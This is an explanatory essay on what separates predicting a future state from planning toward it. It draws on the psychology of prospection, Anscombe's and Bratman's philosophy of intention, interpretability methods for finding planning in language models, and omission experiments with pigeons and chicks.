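# Predicting a Future State and Planning Toward It: What Foresight Requires

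## What separates predicting a future state from planning toward it

In ordinary speech, foresight means seeing what is coming and doing something about it in time. Psychologists, philosophers and students of animal behaviour have long asked who has it, and researchers who study the insides of neural networks now ask the same about machines. They disagree partly about the facts and partly about what the word requires, because a system can carry information about what will happen next without doing anything to prepare for it or bring it about.

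A forecaster looks at the pressure charts on Monday evening and expects rain on Tuesday. A man who walks two miles to work hears her forecast and takes an umbrella. Both expect rain, but only the walker acts on that expectation, because he wants to arrive dry. He has two future states in mind, the rain he expects and the dry arrival he is trying to bring about, and both are needed to explain why he takes the umbrella.

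### Four conditions

*Future encoding* is information about a later state, word or move that someone could read from a system's present internal state, whether or not the system uses it. The forecaster has it. A barometer in an empty house also has it in a weak sense, because the pressure inside it carries information about tomorrow's weather even though nobody is there to act on it.

A *goal representation* is a representation of a future state that the system adjusts its behaviour to bring about. Representing the state as likely is not enough. A forecaster who predicts rain on Tuesday may recheck her charts because she cares about being right, but then her goal is accuracy, not rain. A rainmaker who represents the same rainy Tuesday would have rain as a goal, because he would be acting to bring it about.

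*Means-selection* is producing an earlier step because it leads to the represented goal, so that the step changes when the goal changes or when the link between them changes. Suppose the walker does want to arrive dry, and will run for a doorway when the drops start, but carries his umbrella every day of the year out of habit. The umbrella serves his goal, but he did not pick it for that reason. To find this out, one has to change the link or the goal. If he is told that the umbrella has a hole in it, or that he is walking to the swimming pool and need not care about getting wet, he still takes it. A walker who had selected the umbrella as a means would leave it at home. Running for the doorway is also a choice of means, so each step has to be tested separately, since the same man can select the doorway as a means but not the umbrella.

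*Guidance of output* means that the represented goal or plan controls what the system finally does. The walker may decide at breakfast to take an umbrella, then get a phone call and go out without it. He had a goal and had chosen the means, but the plan had no effect on what he did. Some people would say he had foresight but forgot to act on it, while others would say that foresight has to guide action to count as foresight. They disagree about the concept, so more facts about the walker would not settle the question.

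### How psychologists divide thinking about the future

Psychologists use the broad term prospection for the ability to represent what might happen in the future. It includes guessing how one will feel about an event, remembering to do something later, and imagining oneself in a future scene, which some researchers call mental time travel. *A taxonomy of prospection* (Szpunar, Spreng and Schacter, 2014) divides prospection into four modes: simulation, prediction, intention and planning. The definitions here come from a later chapter, *Toward a Taxonomy of Future Thinking* (Szpunar, Spreng and Schacter, 2016). Simulation is constructing a detailed mental representation of the future. Prediction is estimating how likely an outcome is, or how one will react to it. Intention is the mental act of setting a goal, and planning is identifying and organising the steps toward it. The chapter borrows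 an older definition of planning as deciding in advance what one will do to reach a goal.

Each mode can concern a particular event in one's own life (the "episodic" end of a scale) or a general state of the world (the "semantic" end). Intending to pick up bread on the way home is episodic, while a firm's target of 10% growth is semantic. Some cases fall in between, such as resolving to make a career in business, which is personal but not tied to a particular occasion.

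The modes match the four conditions only roughly. Prediction is close to future encoding, but Szpunar and colleagues use the term for a person's estimate, which a barometer reading is not. Intention corresponds to goal representation and planning to means-selection. Simulation has no counterpart among the conditions, and should not have one, since a person can picture a wedding in detail without expecting or wanting it. Guidance of output has no corresponding mode. The chapter discusses it as a memory problem, because people set goals and then forget them. They do better when they state in advance when and where they will act, in the form "when X occurs, I will perform Y". The chapter does not count such an if-then rule as full planning, which on most accounts includes organising a complex sequence of actions.

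The taxonomy is weak evidence that the mind has four separate faculties, and Szpunar and colleagues did not offer it as such. When people described how they would carry out a mock shopping trip, their descriptions included simulation, prediction and the forming of intentions. Brain imaging shows that planning toward personal goals draws on the same network as simulation, coupled with a second network that supports control and goal-directed thought. In patients, the clearest splits are between episodic and semantic thinking about the future. One man with amnesia could not reliably say what he might do in the future, yet could discuss problems that the world might face. Patients with frontal-lobe damage plan badly, but Szpunar and colleagues noted that much less was known about whether they also simulate and predict badly. That comparison would show whether planning can be impaired while prediction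 is intact. *Beyond the episodic–semantic continuum* points out that they also expected the taxonomy to need revision.

*What are the essential cognitive requirements for prospection (thinking about the future)?* (Osman, 2014) gives goals a larger role. Osman proposes that prospection is fundamentally a matter of discovering goals and maintaining them by learning what causes what. She argues that memory for past episodes and mental simulation are sufficient for prospection but not necessary. If she is right, it doesn't matter how sharply someone pictures the future, and a forecast alone leaves out the critical part, which is the goal.

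### How a language model writes

We can at least ask people whether they are planning toward a future state. The question has to be put differently for a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, and the way such a program writes makes it seem at first that it can't be planning.

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, the network estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, which *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes as a conditional distribution over the next token. The program draws one token according to those probabilities, or takes the most likely one, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. No step in this procedure writes down an ending in advance. The network passes the text through a stack of layers. At every layer,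 each token has its own list of numbers, called its activations, and the computation for a later token can use the activations of earlier ones.

Many people have concluded that next-token predictors are ill-suited to planning. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) makes this concern precise with a path-finding problem in which the model can get the first step right only by working back along the whole path from its end. A next-token predictor can fail on this problem even when tested on the same distribution it was trained on. But the result concerns learning on one kind of problem, and it does not show that a trained model never represents an ending before writing toward it.

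Current systems also write out plans. Before answering, they produce a chain of thought, which is a series of intermediate steps in ordinary text. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) call planning explicit when the plan is part of the model's output and implicit when it is part of the hidden activations. The written plan does not reliably reveal the hidden one. Maar and colleagues note that when experimenters biased models toward a wrong answer, the models often produced a chain of thought justifying it, which suggests that the answer was already influencing the model before the reasoning appeared. Ma and Rui (2026) point out in *Where's the Plan?* that standard tests of behaviour cannot detect planning that stays in the activations, so those tests may underestimate it. There is little doubt that models can write plans, but it is still unclear what the network represents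 when it has not written one.

### Two writers, one set of lines

Reading more of the output can't settle this, as a small example shows. The words in the example come from a couplet that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote in a 2025 experiment, where the second line had to rhyme with "grab it". The numbers are invented.

Suppose the line ends in "rabbit" with probability 0.6 and in "habit" with probability 0.4. The word in the middle of the line is either "starving" or "powerful". It is "starving" with probability 0.9 when the line ends in "rabbit" and 0.1 when it ends in "habit".

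One writer picks the ending of a line first, choosing "rabbit" with probability 0.6, and then picks a middle word to suit it. She picks "starving" with probability 0.9 if the ending is "rabbit" and 0.1 if it is not, and otherwise picks "powerful". Another writer goes word by word and picks the ending only when he reaches it, which *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) calls improvisation. He can produce the same lines with the same probabilities by writing "starving" with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, and then "rabbit" with probability 0.54 / 0.58 (about 0.93) after "starving" or 0.06 / 0.42 (about 0.14) after "powerful".

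| Line | Ending first | Word by word | Probability of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| starving … rabbit | 0.6 × 0.9 | 0.58 × 0.93 | 0.54 |
| powerful … rabbit | 0.6 × 0.1 | 0.42 × 0.14 | 0.06 |
| starving … habit | 0.4 × 0.1 | 0.58 × 0.07 | 0.04 |
| powerful … habit | 0.4 × 0.9 | 0.42 × 0.86 | 0.36 |

The two columns agree, apart from rounding, and the chain rule of probability guarantees it:

P(middle, ending) = P(ending) × P(middle | ending) = P(middle) × P(ending | middle).

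The same holds for a line or a book of any length. For any distribution of texts that a careful planner produces, some set of next-word probabilities produces exactly the same distribution. Even a million lines from each writer would not help tell them apart, because the two distributions are identical.

The same ambiguity arises with people. *Back to the Future* (2025), on how people choose words when producing a sentence, measures how informative the present word and the coming words are about each other. In its example, "rabbit" is 1.55 times as likely after "starving" as it is overall (0.93 against 0.6), and "starving" is 1.55 times as likely before "rabbit" as it is overall (0.9 against 0.58). Because the ratio is the same in both directions, it is equally consistent with a speaker whose settled ending constrains the present word and with one who simulates possible continuations and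 picks a word that makes them easier.

The word-by-word writer could get his 0.58 in at least two ways. He may have read thousands of such lines and learned that "starving" comes in 58 of every hundred, in which case he represents no ending when he writes it. Or he may consider both endings each time and calculate the figure from them. Then he represents "rabbit" and "habit" before the first word, and his choice depends on them, though he has committed himself to neither. So at least three different internal processes could produce the same table.

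One observable difference between the routes is how they are learned. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) considers strings that name two siblings and then their parent. The natural method is to choose the parent first and then its children. The paper argues that a model trained to predict the next token falls into a shortcut and then has to learn the second sibling from the first, which would take examples of every pair of siblings. Good performance after seeing few of the pairs is therefore some reason to suspect a plan, though this evidence is indirect and depends on knowing what was in the training data.

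A better approach is to interfere, for example by making "rabbit" unavailable before the first word. The writer who picks endings first now always settles on "habit" and writes "starving" only one time in ten. The writer who had merely learned the 0.58 probability, and whose output was identical before the change, still writes "starving" 58 times in a hundred and is then stuck with a "starving habit". The writer who sums over endings also drops to one in ten, so this interference alone does not separate him from the writer who commits to an ending. To tell those two apart, one would need to look inside each writer before the first word and see whether one ending is represented or both. Finished lines are therefore not enough to tell planning from prediction, which takes evidence about the inside of the system or about what it does after a change.

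### Looking inside a network

Neural networks suit this inquiry because researchers can read and overwrite any activation. They mostly use four tools to do so.

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a model's activations. Ma and Rui save the activations at the end of a couplet's first line, record the word the model later used to rhyme, and train a probe to predict that word from the activations alone. Their probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up a score for each word, and turns the scores into probabilities. This simplicity matters because a flexible enough probe can memorise the right answers. If the probe also predicts well on couplets outside its training set, the activations contain information about the rhyme word.

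That establishes only future encoding. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the counterexample of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its tokens far ahead, yet counting in twos takes no planning. A model may also encode information about the future without using it. For example, the activations at a line break may contain the rhyme sound only because that position drew on the rhyming word just before it, and no later computation may use it. *Before the Choice* (2026) lists three possible sources for a decoded signal. The network may encode the layout of its environment, it may have computed the consequences on the spot, or the decoder may have learned to reconstruct the answer. More than one of these can be true.

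*Activation patching* tests whether a network uses the information in its activations. The researcher runs the network on a first line that ends in "fright", then on one with a different rhyme, and saves the activations from the second run. She then repeats the first run, replacing the activations at one layer and one position with the saved ones. If the couplet's second line now rhymes with the line from the other run, the output depends on what was stored at that spot. If the output doesn't change, the spot probably did not matter, even if a probe could accurately read the rhyme from it.

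*Steering* shifts the activations in a chosen direction, whereas patching replaces them. Maar and colleagues average the activations over lines that rhyme with "pain", subtract the average over lines that rhyme with "sick", and multiply the difference by 1.5. They add the result at a single token of a "sick" line, then check which rhyme the model produces and which words it writes before the rhyme.

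Researchers can make more specific changes by using *features*, which are directions or units in the activations that they have tied to one concept, such as a particular word. To find features, they train a helper network to re-express the activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, so that each entry ideally stands for one thing. They label an entry by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the words it makes more likely. They can then set it to zero or multiply it (fivefold, in some of Hanna and Ameisen's tests). In the Claude experiment, when researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line that ended in "a powerful habit".

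The strength of this evidence depends on where the output changes. If only the last word changes, the representation controls the ending, but the words before it may have other causes. Evidence of means-selection requires the words in between to change too. Nainani and colleagues include this requirement in their test. They count a feature as planning for a later word only if it encodes that word and if suppressing the feature early changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and removes the later word from the text. If a feature has an effect only just before the word appears, they count it as improvisation. A large enough change to the activations turns the output into nonsense, which also lacks the later word, so they label those cases "can't say".

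Nobody can do this to a raven or to the man with the umbrella, so the evidence has to come from their behaviour. A researcher can change what the subject wants, or whether the step still leads to it, and see whether the step changes too. The change must be new to the subject. Someone who has often had a torn umbrella may have learned to leave torn umbrellas at home without thinking about arriving dry, just as the word-by-word writer could learn a separate set of probabilities for days when "rabbit" is off the list.

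## The shopper's list and the detective's list: prediction and intention in philosophy

The man with the umbrella expects rain and intends to arrive dry. He could say "It's going to rain" and "I'm going to get there dry," and the grammar wouldn't show which of the two he is working toward. Much of what philosophers now say about the difference between predicting and intending goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957).

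### Two lists with the same words

Anscombe observes that "I am going to be sick" is usually a prediction, while "I am going to take a walk" usually expresses an intention. Most people feel the difference at once, but she refuses to base a theory on that feeling and thinks introspection is useless for explaining it. She defines "prediction" broadly enough to include orders and expressions of intention as well as estimates of the future, so the future tense can't distinguish the two remarks.

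An expression of intention differs from a prediction in how the speaker would back it up. If you ask a man why he is going to be sick, he gives evidence, such as the oysters he ate or the way his stomach feels. If you ask him why he is going to take a walk, he says that he wants some air or has a letter to post. These are reasons for walking, not evidence that he will walk. He could also answer, "No particular reason." According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who says he will do something expresses an intention, and not a mere prediction, if the question "Why?" applies in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. This rule is only as clear as the idea of a reason for acting, so Anscombe spends much of the book on that idea before she returns to intentions for the future.

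Her best-known example concerns a man who goes round a town with a shopping list, either his own or one his wife gave him. A detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If neither makes a mistake, the two lists contain the same words. If the shopper's list has "butter" on it and he buys margarine, he can't fix the mistake by changing the word on the list, because the mistake is in what he bought. If the detective's list has "butter" on it when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the list, and the detective should correct it. Anscombe calls the shopper's error a mistake of performance, as opposed to one of judgment.

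Philosophers now call this a difference in *direction of fit*. The detective's list has to fit the basket, whereas the basket has to fit the shopper's list. Beliefs and forecasts work like the detective's list, and intentions and orders work like the shopper's. Anscombe's detective writes his list as the man shops, but suppose he has followed the man every Saturday for a year and writes down "butter" before the man leaves the house. Both lists are now about the future. If the man picks up margarine instead, the detective's mistake is still in what he predicted, and the shopper's is still in what he did.

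Not every mismatch is a slip on the shopper's part. If the shop has run out of butter, his belief about the shop was wrong, and if he has changed his mind, nothing was wrong. Anscombe's claim covers the remaining mismatches.

There are two ways to state direction of fit, and they can give different answers. Anscombe asks where the mistake lies, while the Routledge article explains the difference by the detective's response to a mismatch, which is to alter his list. A shopper who crosses out "butter" to avoid an argument also alters his list, but he has still bought the wrong thing. With an animal or a machine, there may be no agreed fact about what counts as its mistake, and then an observer can only make the representation and the world disagree and see which of them the system changes. Even a thermostat passes this test. In a cold room, a thermometer changes its reading, but a thermostat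 set to 20 degrees turns on the heating and changes the room. Few people would say that a thermostat has foresight, so a theory of intention has to require more.

### Two bombers and the same deaths

An account of intention has to explain how someone can foresee a result and knowingly cause it without aiming at it. Anscombe describes a man whose job is to pump water into a house. He finds out that the water is poisoned and keeps pumping. When asked why he is poisoning the people inside, he replies that he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. He has given a reason for pumping but not for poisoning anyone. Elsewhere she proposes a check on claims about purpose. If a man says he is doing one thing in order to bring about another, he can't also accept that the second won't happen if he does the first. By this check, poisoning the people is not the pumper's purpose, because he could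 learn that the poison was harmless and keep pumping for the same reason as before.

The American philosopher Michael Bratman gives a cleaner pair of cases in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), which Di Nucci quotes at length in *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*. Two pilots want to help win a war by weakening the enemy, and both intend to do it by dropping bombs. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school, killing the children and terrorising the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant. He knows that the school is next to the plant and that his bombs will kill the children, but after much worry he has decided that destroying the plant is worth it. Both pilots expect the same deaths, but only Terror Bomber intends them, as his means to victory.

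Moral philosophers had long used such pairs to argue about the doctrine of double effect, the principle that causing a harm as a foreseen side effect is sometimes permissible when causing it as a means would be wrong. Bratman was more interested in the ordinary psychology behind the principle. He asked what roles Terror Bomber's intention plays in his thinking that Strategic Bomber's expectation doesn't play in his, and found three.

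Someone who intends an outcome has to work out how to bring it about. Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children, which includes finding out when they will be in school. Strategic Bomber has to work out how to destroy the plant. He is sure that the children will die, but he never needs to ask how to kill them. For any system, we can ask whether representing an outcome leads it to look for ways to bring that outcome about. One could test this by blocking the usual route and seeing whether the system finds another.

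Intending an outcome also means ruling out options that conflict with it. Suppose each pilot is considering a troop movement that would bring some military advantage but would also alarm the enemy into evacuating the school. Terror Bomber has to reject it because it would wreck his plan. Strategic Bomber has no such objection and may well be relieved by the evacuation. So one can ask whether a system rejects options that would prevent the outcome, even when they have other advantages.

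Finally, an agent monitors progress toward an intended outcome and adjusts what he does. If Terror Bomber learns in mid-air that the children have moved to another school, he will try to find them and take his bombs there, while Strategic Bomber will fly on to the plant. We can ask whether any other system detects when events drift from the outcome and changes what it does to bring them back.

Unlike Anscombe's "Why?", these questions don't need a subject who can answer. The question about means tests for means-selection, and the question about adjusting tests whether a goal representation guides what the system does. The computer scientists Cohen and Levesque formalized Bratman's three roles in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), partly as a specification for artificial agents. They concentrated on when an agent may drop a goal. In their theory, an agent keeps pursuing what it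 intends until it believes that it has succeeded, that success is impossible, or that the reason for the goal has lapsed. This is a useful addition, because a system that keeps looking for butter with butter already in the basket is probably following a routine.

Bratman showed that an agent can aim at something without meeting all three marks. He imagined someone playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. The player knows that the games are linked so that he can't hit both targets. He looks for means to each hit and corrects his aim as he goes, so he is trying for both. But he doesn't let his attempt at one rule out his attempt at the other, and he is not being unreasonable. Bratman concluded that the player intends neither hit and only "endeavours" to make each one. Kieran Setiya, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009),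 reports the objection that this adds mental states that closely resemble intentions. Some philosophers say instead that the player intends both hits, and that the demand for consistency is real but can be outweighed. On either view he has two goals, so a system that fails to rule out conflicting options may still have a goal representation.

Di Nucci raises a different difficulty, that Bratman's story leaves out what each pilot believes about causes. Each pilot may or may not believe that killing the children would weaken the enemy, and may or may not believe that destroying the plant would, which makes sixteen combinations. In twelve, at least one pilot is carrying out a plan he doesn't think will work. In three of the other four, the pilots have different beliefs, and for all we know, Strategic Bomber would have bombed the school if he had shared Terror Bomber's beliefs. In the last, both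 pilots hold both beliefs. They want the same thing and expect the same results from the same actions, so it is hard to see where the difference in intention comes from. Di Nucci compares the choice to that of Buridan's ass, which stood between two identical bales of hay with no reason to prefer either. He argues that if Terror Bomber is worse, it is because he chose to kill children when he thought destroying the plant would work just as well.

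This is a serious objection to using the pilots to defend double effect, but a weaker one to Bratman's account of what an intention does. Two people with the same beliefs and wishes can settle on different plans, and they will then attend to different things. The objection does make the test harder to run. Suppose Strategic Bomber also believes killing the children would help, and hears on the way that the plant is empty. He might turn to the school, and someone who saw only the turn would conclude that he had been after the children from the start. To find out what he was aiming at, one has to move the children, leave the plant where it is, and see whether he changes course.

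### Intentions as beliefs

Bratman treats intention as a distinct kind of attitude that controls conduct and resists reconsideration. J. David Velleman argued in *Practical Reflection* (1989) that an intention is a self-fulfilling expectation that the person holds out of a desire to see it fulfilled, and that represents itself as such.

Velleman's argument starts from the claim that people want to know what they are doing. They can find out by watching themselves and forming a belief to match, or they can form the belief first and then do what they believe they will do. A diner reading a menu has no evidence about whether he will have the salad or the soup, yet he can say "I'll have the salad" and be right, because he will then have the salad. Velleman holds that the diner may expect whichever he likes, since whichever he expects will come true. In later work he replaced the desire for self-knowledge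 with an aim that operates below the level of the person's own wishes. In his *Replies to Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason*, he writes that an agent aims in the first place to know what he is doing now, and mostly manages it by knowing what he is about to do.

Philosophers call this kind of view *cognitivism* about intention. Its core claim, as Clark puts it in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, is that intending to do something entails believing that you will do it. There are several good arguments for it. People ordinarily express an intention by saying "I am going to do it", which sounds like the statement of a belief. Paul Grice noticed that it is odd to say "I intend to do it, but I might not." Cognitivism also explains how people know what they are doing without having to watch themselves, since on this view knowing it is part of intending it.

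Cognitivism's most impressive result is its explanation of why people should choose means to their ends. Suppose I intend to be in Paris on Friday and know that I can't get there without renewing my passport, but I don't intend to renew it. According to the cognitivist, I believe that I will be in Paris and that this requires renewing my passport, but I fail to draw the obvious conclusion that I will renew it. If this works, the demand that people choose means to their ends, which seemed to separate planning from prediction, is a demand for ordinary consistency in prediction.

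Bratman replied that I could repair my beliefs without forming any intention. For instance, I could come to believe that I will renew the passport because my mother will nag me until I do. My beliefs would then be consistent, but I still wouldn't be planning my trip. The cognitivist has to explain why I should intend to renew the passport when the belief alone would restore consistency.

Bratman's other well-known objection is that Velleman's mechanism applies too widely. If people have a general tendency to make their expectations about themselves come true, it should work on all such expectations. Someone who believes that he is about to trip over a step or mispronounce a word should feel drawn toward doing so, but he doesn't, at least not in the way that he feels drawn toward what he intends. Velleman's definition doesn't count these beliefs as intentions, because the man doesn't hold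 them out of a desire to see them fulfilled. But the objection is to the tendency that is supposed to move him, which should operate on an expectation whatever its origin.

Other versions of cognitivism don't rely on a general tendency. Three years before Velleman's book, Gilbert Harman proposed that an intention is a belief with the power to guide and motivate action through practical thought, and Setiya later took a similar view. Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing*, hold that intentions are beliefs, but only those that a person holds on the basis of practical reasoning, which is reasoning about what to do. The belief that I will trip rests on the height of the step and my record with steps, so it isn't an intention. This restriction deals with tripping, but it brings back Anscombe's contrast between two ways of backing up a remark about the future. The contrast would disappear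 again if practical reasoning were itself a kind of reasoning about what is true, a possibility Ratoff (2023) examines in *Radical Cognitivism about Practical Reason*.

The bombers are a harder case for the cognitivist. Strategic Bomber believes that he will kill the children, and he believes it because he has reasoned about what to do and decided to drop the bombs. By the cognitivist's own standard, this looks like an intention to kill them, which Bratman's case is meant to rule out. Marušić and Schwenkler answer that he thinks of destroying the plant, but not of the deaths, as a means to winning. That seems right, but "means" can't just mean "something that will help to bring about the end", because he may believe that of the deaths too. A cognitivist therefore still needs an account of what it is to treat something as a means. Bratman's three marks supply one that a cognitivist can borrow.

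It is also unclear whether people always believe they will do what they intend. Setiya gives the example of someone who intends to mail the bills on the way to work but, knowing he is forgetful, doesn't believe he will. Anscombe describes a man who is as certain as he can be that he will break down under torture, but is determined not to. Some cognitivists reply that such people intend only to try. This doesn't explain the case of the bills, since the forgetful man may not expect even to try. A better reply is that belief comes in degrees, and that forming an intention makes a person more confident that he will act than he would otherwise be. This is plausible for most intentions, but it concedes that someone can intend to do something while thinking it unlikely that he will.

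The last major objection is that if deciding is forming a belief, then people form beliefs about the future whenever they like and without sufficient evidence, which Grice called "licensed wishful thinking". Velleman and Harman answered that such a belief is reasonable if the person knows that it will be true once he has it. Critics compare this to a man at the edge of a chasm who has no evidence that he can jump it, but knows that he would succeed if he believed he would. They doubt that his belief would be reasonable, or that ordinary deciding resembles his case.

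None of these arguments has ended the dispute. Clark defends a position between the two camps, on which an intention always comes with a belief but is not even partly that belief. But both sides accept that expecting to do something isn't automatically intending to do it. Cognitivists add a requirement about the reasoning behind the belief or the way it controls what the person does. So cognitivism doesn't support the idea that a forecast is enough for planning. It does threaten an assumption that the two lists encourage, that a single state can't be both a forecast and a goal.

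### Forecasting one's own behaviour

We can usually assume that a forecast of the weather or of a stranger's shopping won't affect what happens. The assumption fails when a system forecasts itself, because the forecast can influence the outcome. Suppose a man has bought butter every Saturday for a year, so he writes "butter" on a piece of paper as a prediction of what he will buy, puts the paper in his pocket and goes shopping. If he comes home with margarine, it isn't obvious whether he made a wrong prediction or bought the wrong thing. If he comes home with butter, either he followed the paper as a shopping list or his forecast was good.

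To tell whether a man's shopping list records what he intends to buy or what he predicts he will buy, one can try changing his reasons, for example by telling him that his guests can't eat butter. A man who intended to buy butter will cross it off, but so will a man who was only predicting, if he knows himself well enough to expect to be considerate. Changing the evidence works better. If the man learns that the receipts he has been reading all year are his neighbour's, he no longer has grounds for a prediction that he will buy butter, but this doesn't affect his reason for buying it if he wants some.

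Another test is to change the forecast and see whether the behaviour changes with it. If it does, the forecast influences the behaviour, but that isn't enough to make it a goal either. A man who expects to mispronounce a word in a speech may become so nervous that he does mispronounce it, even though he wanted to get it right. A real intention can also bring about its own fulfilment through nervousness. In an example that Setiya gives in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone intends to shake as a signal to a confederate, and the intention makes him so nervous that he shakes before he can do it on purpose. Philosophers call this causal deviance, and they disagree about how to specify the right kind of causation.

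Bratman's questions help here because they are about what else the system would do. If the nervous speaker is offered a chance to practise the word, or a synonym that he finds easier, he will take it. An actor who has to mispronounce the same word for a laugh will refuse the synonym, and if he notices that he has said the word correctly, he will say it again wrongly. Both men expect to mispronounce the word, and the expectation helps to make them do it, but only the actor would act to make sure it happens.

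Velleman's agent is harder to classify, because in theory he protects all his expectations about himself to some extent. He is like a weather forecaster who aims for accuracy but can also change the weather to match his forecasts. When he works to make a forecast come true, he may care about the butter or only about being right. To find out which, one could change "butter" to "margarine" on his list while he is out of the room and tell him when he comes back. He will change it back if he wants butter, but if he only wants his list to come out right, he has no reason to and can buy the margarine.

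## Pigeons and rats: expecting food versus acting to get it

An experimenter can test why a pigeon pecks by changing what the pecking does. If the pigeon pecks in order to get food, it should try something else when pecking stops working, as Bratman's Terror Bomber would. Psychologists have tried this with birds that clearly expected food, and most of them kept pecking even though pecking lost them the food.

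### Pigeons that pecked and went without

The usual apparatus is a small chamber with a feeder below a disc, called a key, that the experimenter can light up. Until the late 1960s, psychologists taught pigeons to peck the key by rewarding them for moving closer to it. They regarded the peck as a model case of behaviour learned through its consequences. In 1968 Brown and Jenkins skipped this training. They lit the key and then delivered grain, whether or not the bird had pecked. According to *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, 68 of their 70 pigeons pecked the lit key within 160 trials, and most of them first did so between the 20th and 40th trials. Pigeons in control groups, for which the light did not lead to food, did not peck reliably.

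These pigeons might have thought that pecking worked, since grain did arrive after they pecked. Williams and Williams tested this in 1969. They also lit the key for a few seconds before delivering grain, but now a peck switched off the light and cancelled the grain for that trial. Psychologists call this an omission schedule, because the reward is omitted if the animal responds.

The pigeons kept pecking even though it lost them food. *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* reports that only one bird in the first experiment, P19, collected more than 90% of the available food. Its computer model reproduces the general behaviour of all the other birds with one set of parameter values, and P19's with another. In the simulation, birds that can't hold back from pecking lose almost half of the 50 rewards available in each session, and they don't improve with time. Researchers have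 found similar persistence in rats, rabbits, quail and dogs.

The usual explanation is that the bird keeps associating the light with food, because food still follows the light on every trial when the bird doesn't peck, and pigeons peck at things they associate with food. This explanation does not require the bird to know what its pecking leads to. Some researchers have proposed instead that the pecking is rewarded by the key going dark. On trials without a peck, the key goes dark just before the grain arrives, so the pigeon may have come to find this change rewarding in itself. Even then, the peck would not be a means of getting grain.

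Pigeons are influenced by whether pecking cancels their food, but only weakly. In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams gave each bird some trials with a red key, where a peck cancelled the food, and others with a white key, where pecking had no effect on it. They matched how often food came with the two keys, so that a difference in pecking could not be due to the amount of food. The pigeons were sensitive to the difference between the keys, but they kept pecking the red one, which a hungry animal acting to get food would have stopped doing.

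### Chicks and the food cup that ran away

A peck at a light is a small, stereotyped movement, so one might excuse the pigeons as victims of a reflex. Walking toward food looks much more like something an animal does for a purpose. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tested it by building an alley in which chicks had to walk away from a food cup in order to reach it. (The title refers to Lewis Carroll's Alice, who has to walk the other way to approach things in the looking-glass world.)

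Hershberger first taught forty newly hatched chicks to eat from a cup in a straight alley. He then connected the cup to a device that followed the chick's shadow, so that when the chick moved, the cup moved in the same direction. For twenty chicks, the cup moved twice as far as the chick. If one of these chicks is 10 cm from the cup and walks 5 cm toward it, the cup moves 10 cm and is now 15 cm away. If the chick instead walks 10 cm away from the cup, the cup follows it for 20 cm and ends up beside it. For the other twenty chicks, the controls, the cup moved half as far as the chick, so they could reach a cup 10 cm away by walking 20 cm toward it.

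Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with one minute per trial to reach the cup. For half of each group, only the cup moved, while for the other half, the walls the chick could see moved with it.

| What moved | Cup moved twice as far as the chick | Cup moved half as far as the chick |
|---|---|---|
| The cup alone | 35% of trials successful | 99% |
| Everything the chick could see | 22% | 94% |

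No chick in either experimental group did as well as the worst chick in the matching control group. Half of the chicks in the hardest condition never got beyond the first starting position, 7.6 cm from the cup, and on average they reached the cup less than once in ten trials. The experimental chicks weren't slow, and some ran after the cup so fast that they slipped and fell. When Hershberger turned off the device at the end, every group reached the cup on at least 96% of trials.

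Some chicks did better. When the cup moved alone, they could go to a piece of glitter tape that marked the spot on the wall where they and the cup would meet. All of them got better at this and then got worse, because with practice they began to turn toward the cup too early, which chased it away. In the harder condition, a bird that Hershberger calls Chick No. 3 succeeded on all but 6 of his last 60 trials. He stood sideways with his head up, sidestepped to the left until the tape was in front of him, and then lowered his head to eat. If he lowered it too early or too late, he chased the cup like the others, though he soon gave up and went back to sidestepping. This routine worked as long as he kept his eyes off the food. His success doesn't tell us whether he chose the routine as a means of getting food or whether the movement became more frequent because food had followed it.

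Hershberger thought that a chick selects something to approach, and that its legs then move automatically to make that thing loom larger. The thermostat in the last section works in a similar way. If it were wired backwards, it would keep heating a hot room as the temperature rose. On Hershberger's account, the chick still has a very simple goal representation, since its behaviour normally closes the gap to the food, but it can't choose a different movement when the usual one widens the gap. The chicks were only a few days old and had hardly walked, so the experiment shows this only about inexperienced chicks, and an older bird might do better.

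### Two criteria for acting toward a goal

In *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990), the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson used cases like these to argue that an animal's behaviour can look purposeful without being so. They proposed treating an action as goal-directed only if it depends on both the animal's knowledge that the action causes the outcome and the outcome's current value to the animal. They called the knowledge an instrumental belief and the valuing of the outcome a desire, and required the two to combine rationally to produce the action.

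To test for means-selection, an experimenter can check the first criterion by changing what the action does and the second by changing the outcome's value. An omission schedule is a drastic version of the first test, and the pigeons and chicks failed it.

The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that the chicks may have reasonably believed that approaching the cup would get them food. They reached it on about 30% of trials, which might be enough to sustain such a belief. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, replied with the record of one pigeon over 40 trials on an omission schedule. At first the bird pecked steadily and got nothing, so the light stopped signalling food and the pecking died away. Then the food came back, the light signalled food again, and the pecking returned. The bird went through this cycle twice. If the bird kept pecking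 because it believed pecking produced food, getting food when it held back should have weakened that belief, but this food started the pecking again.

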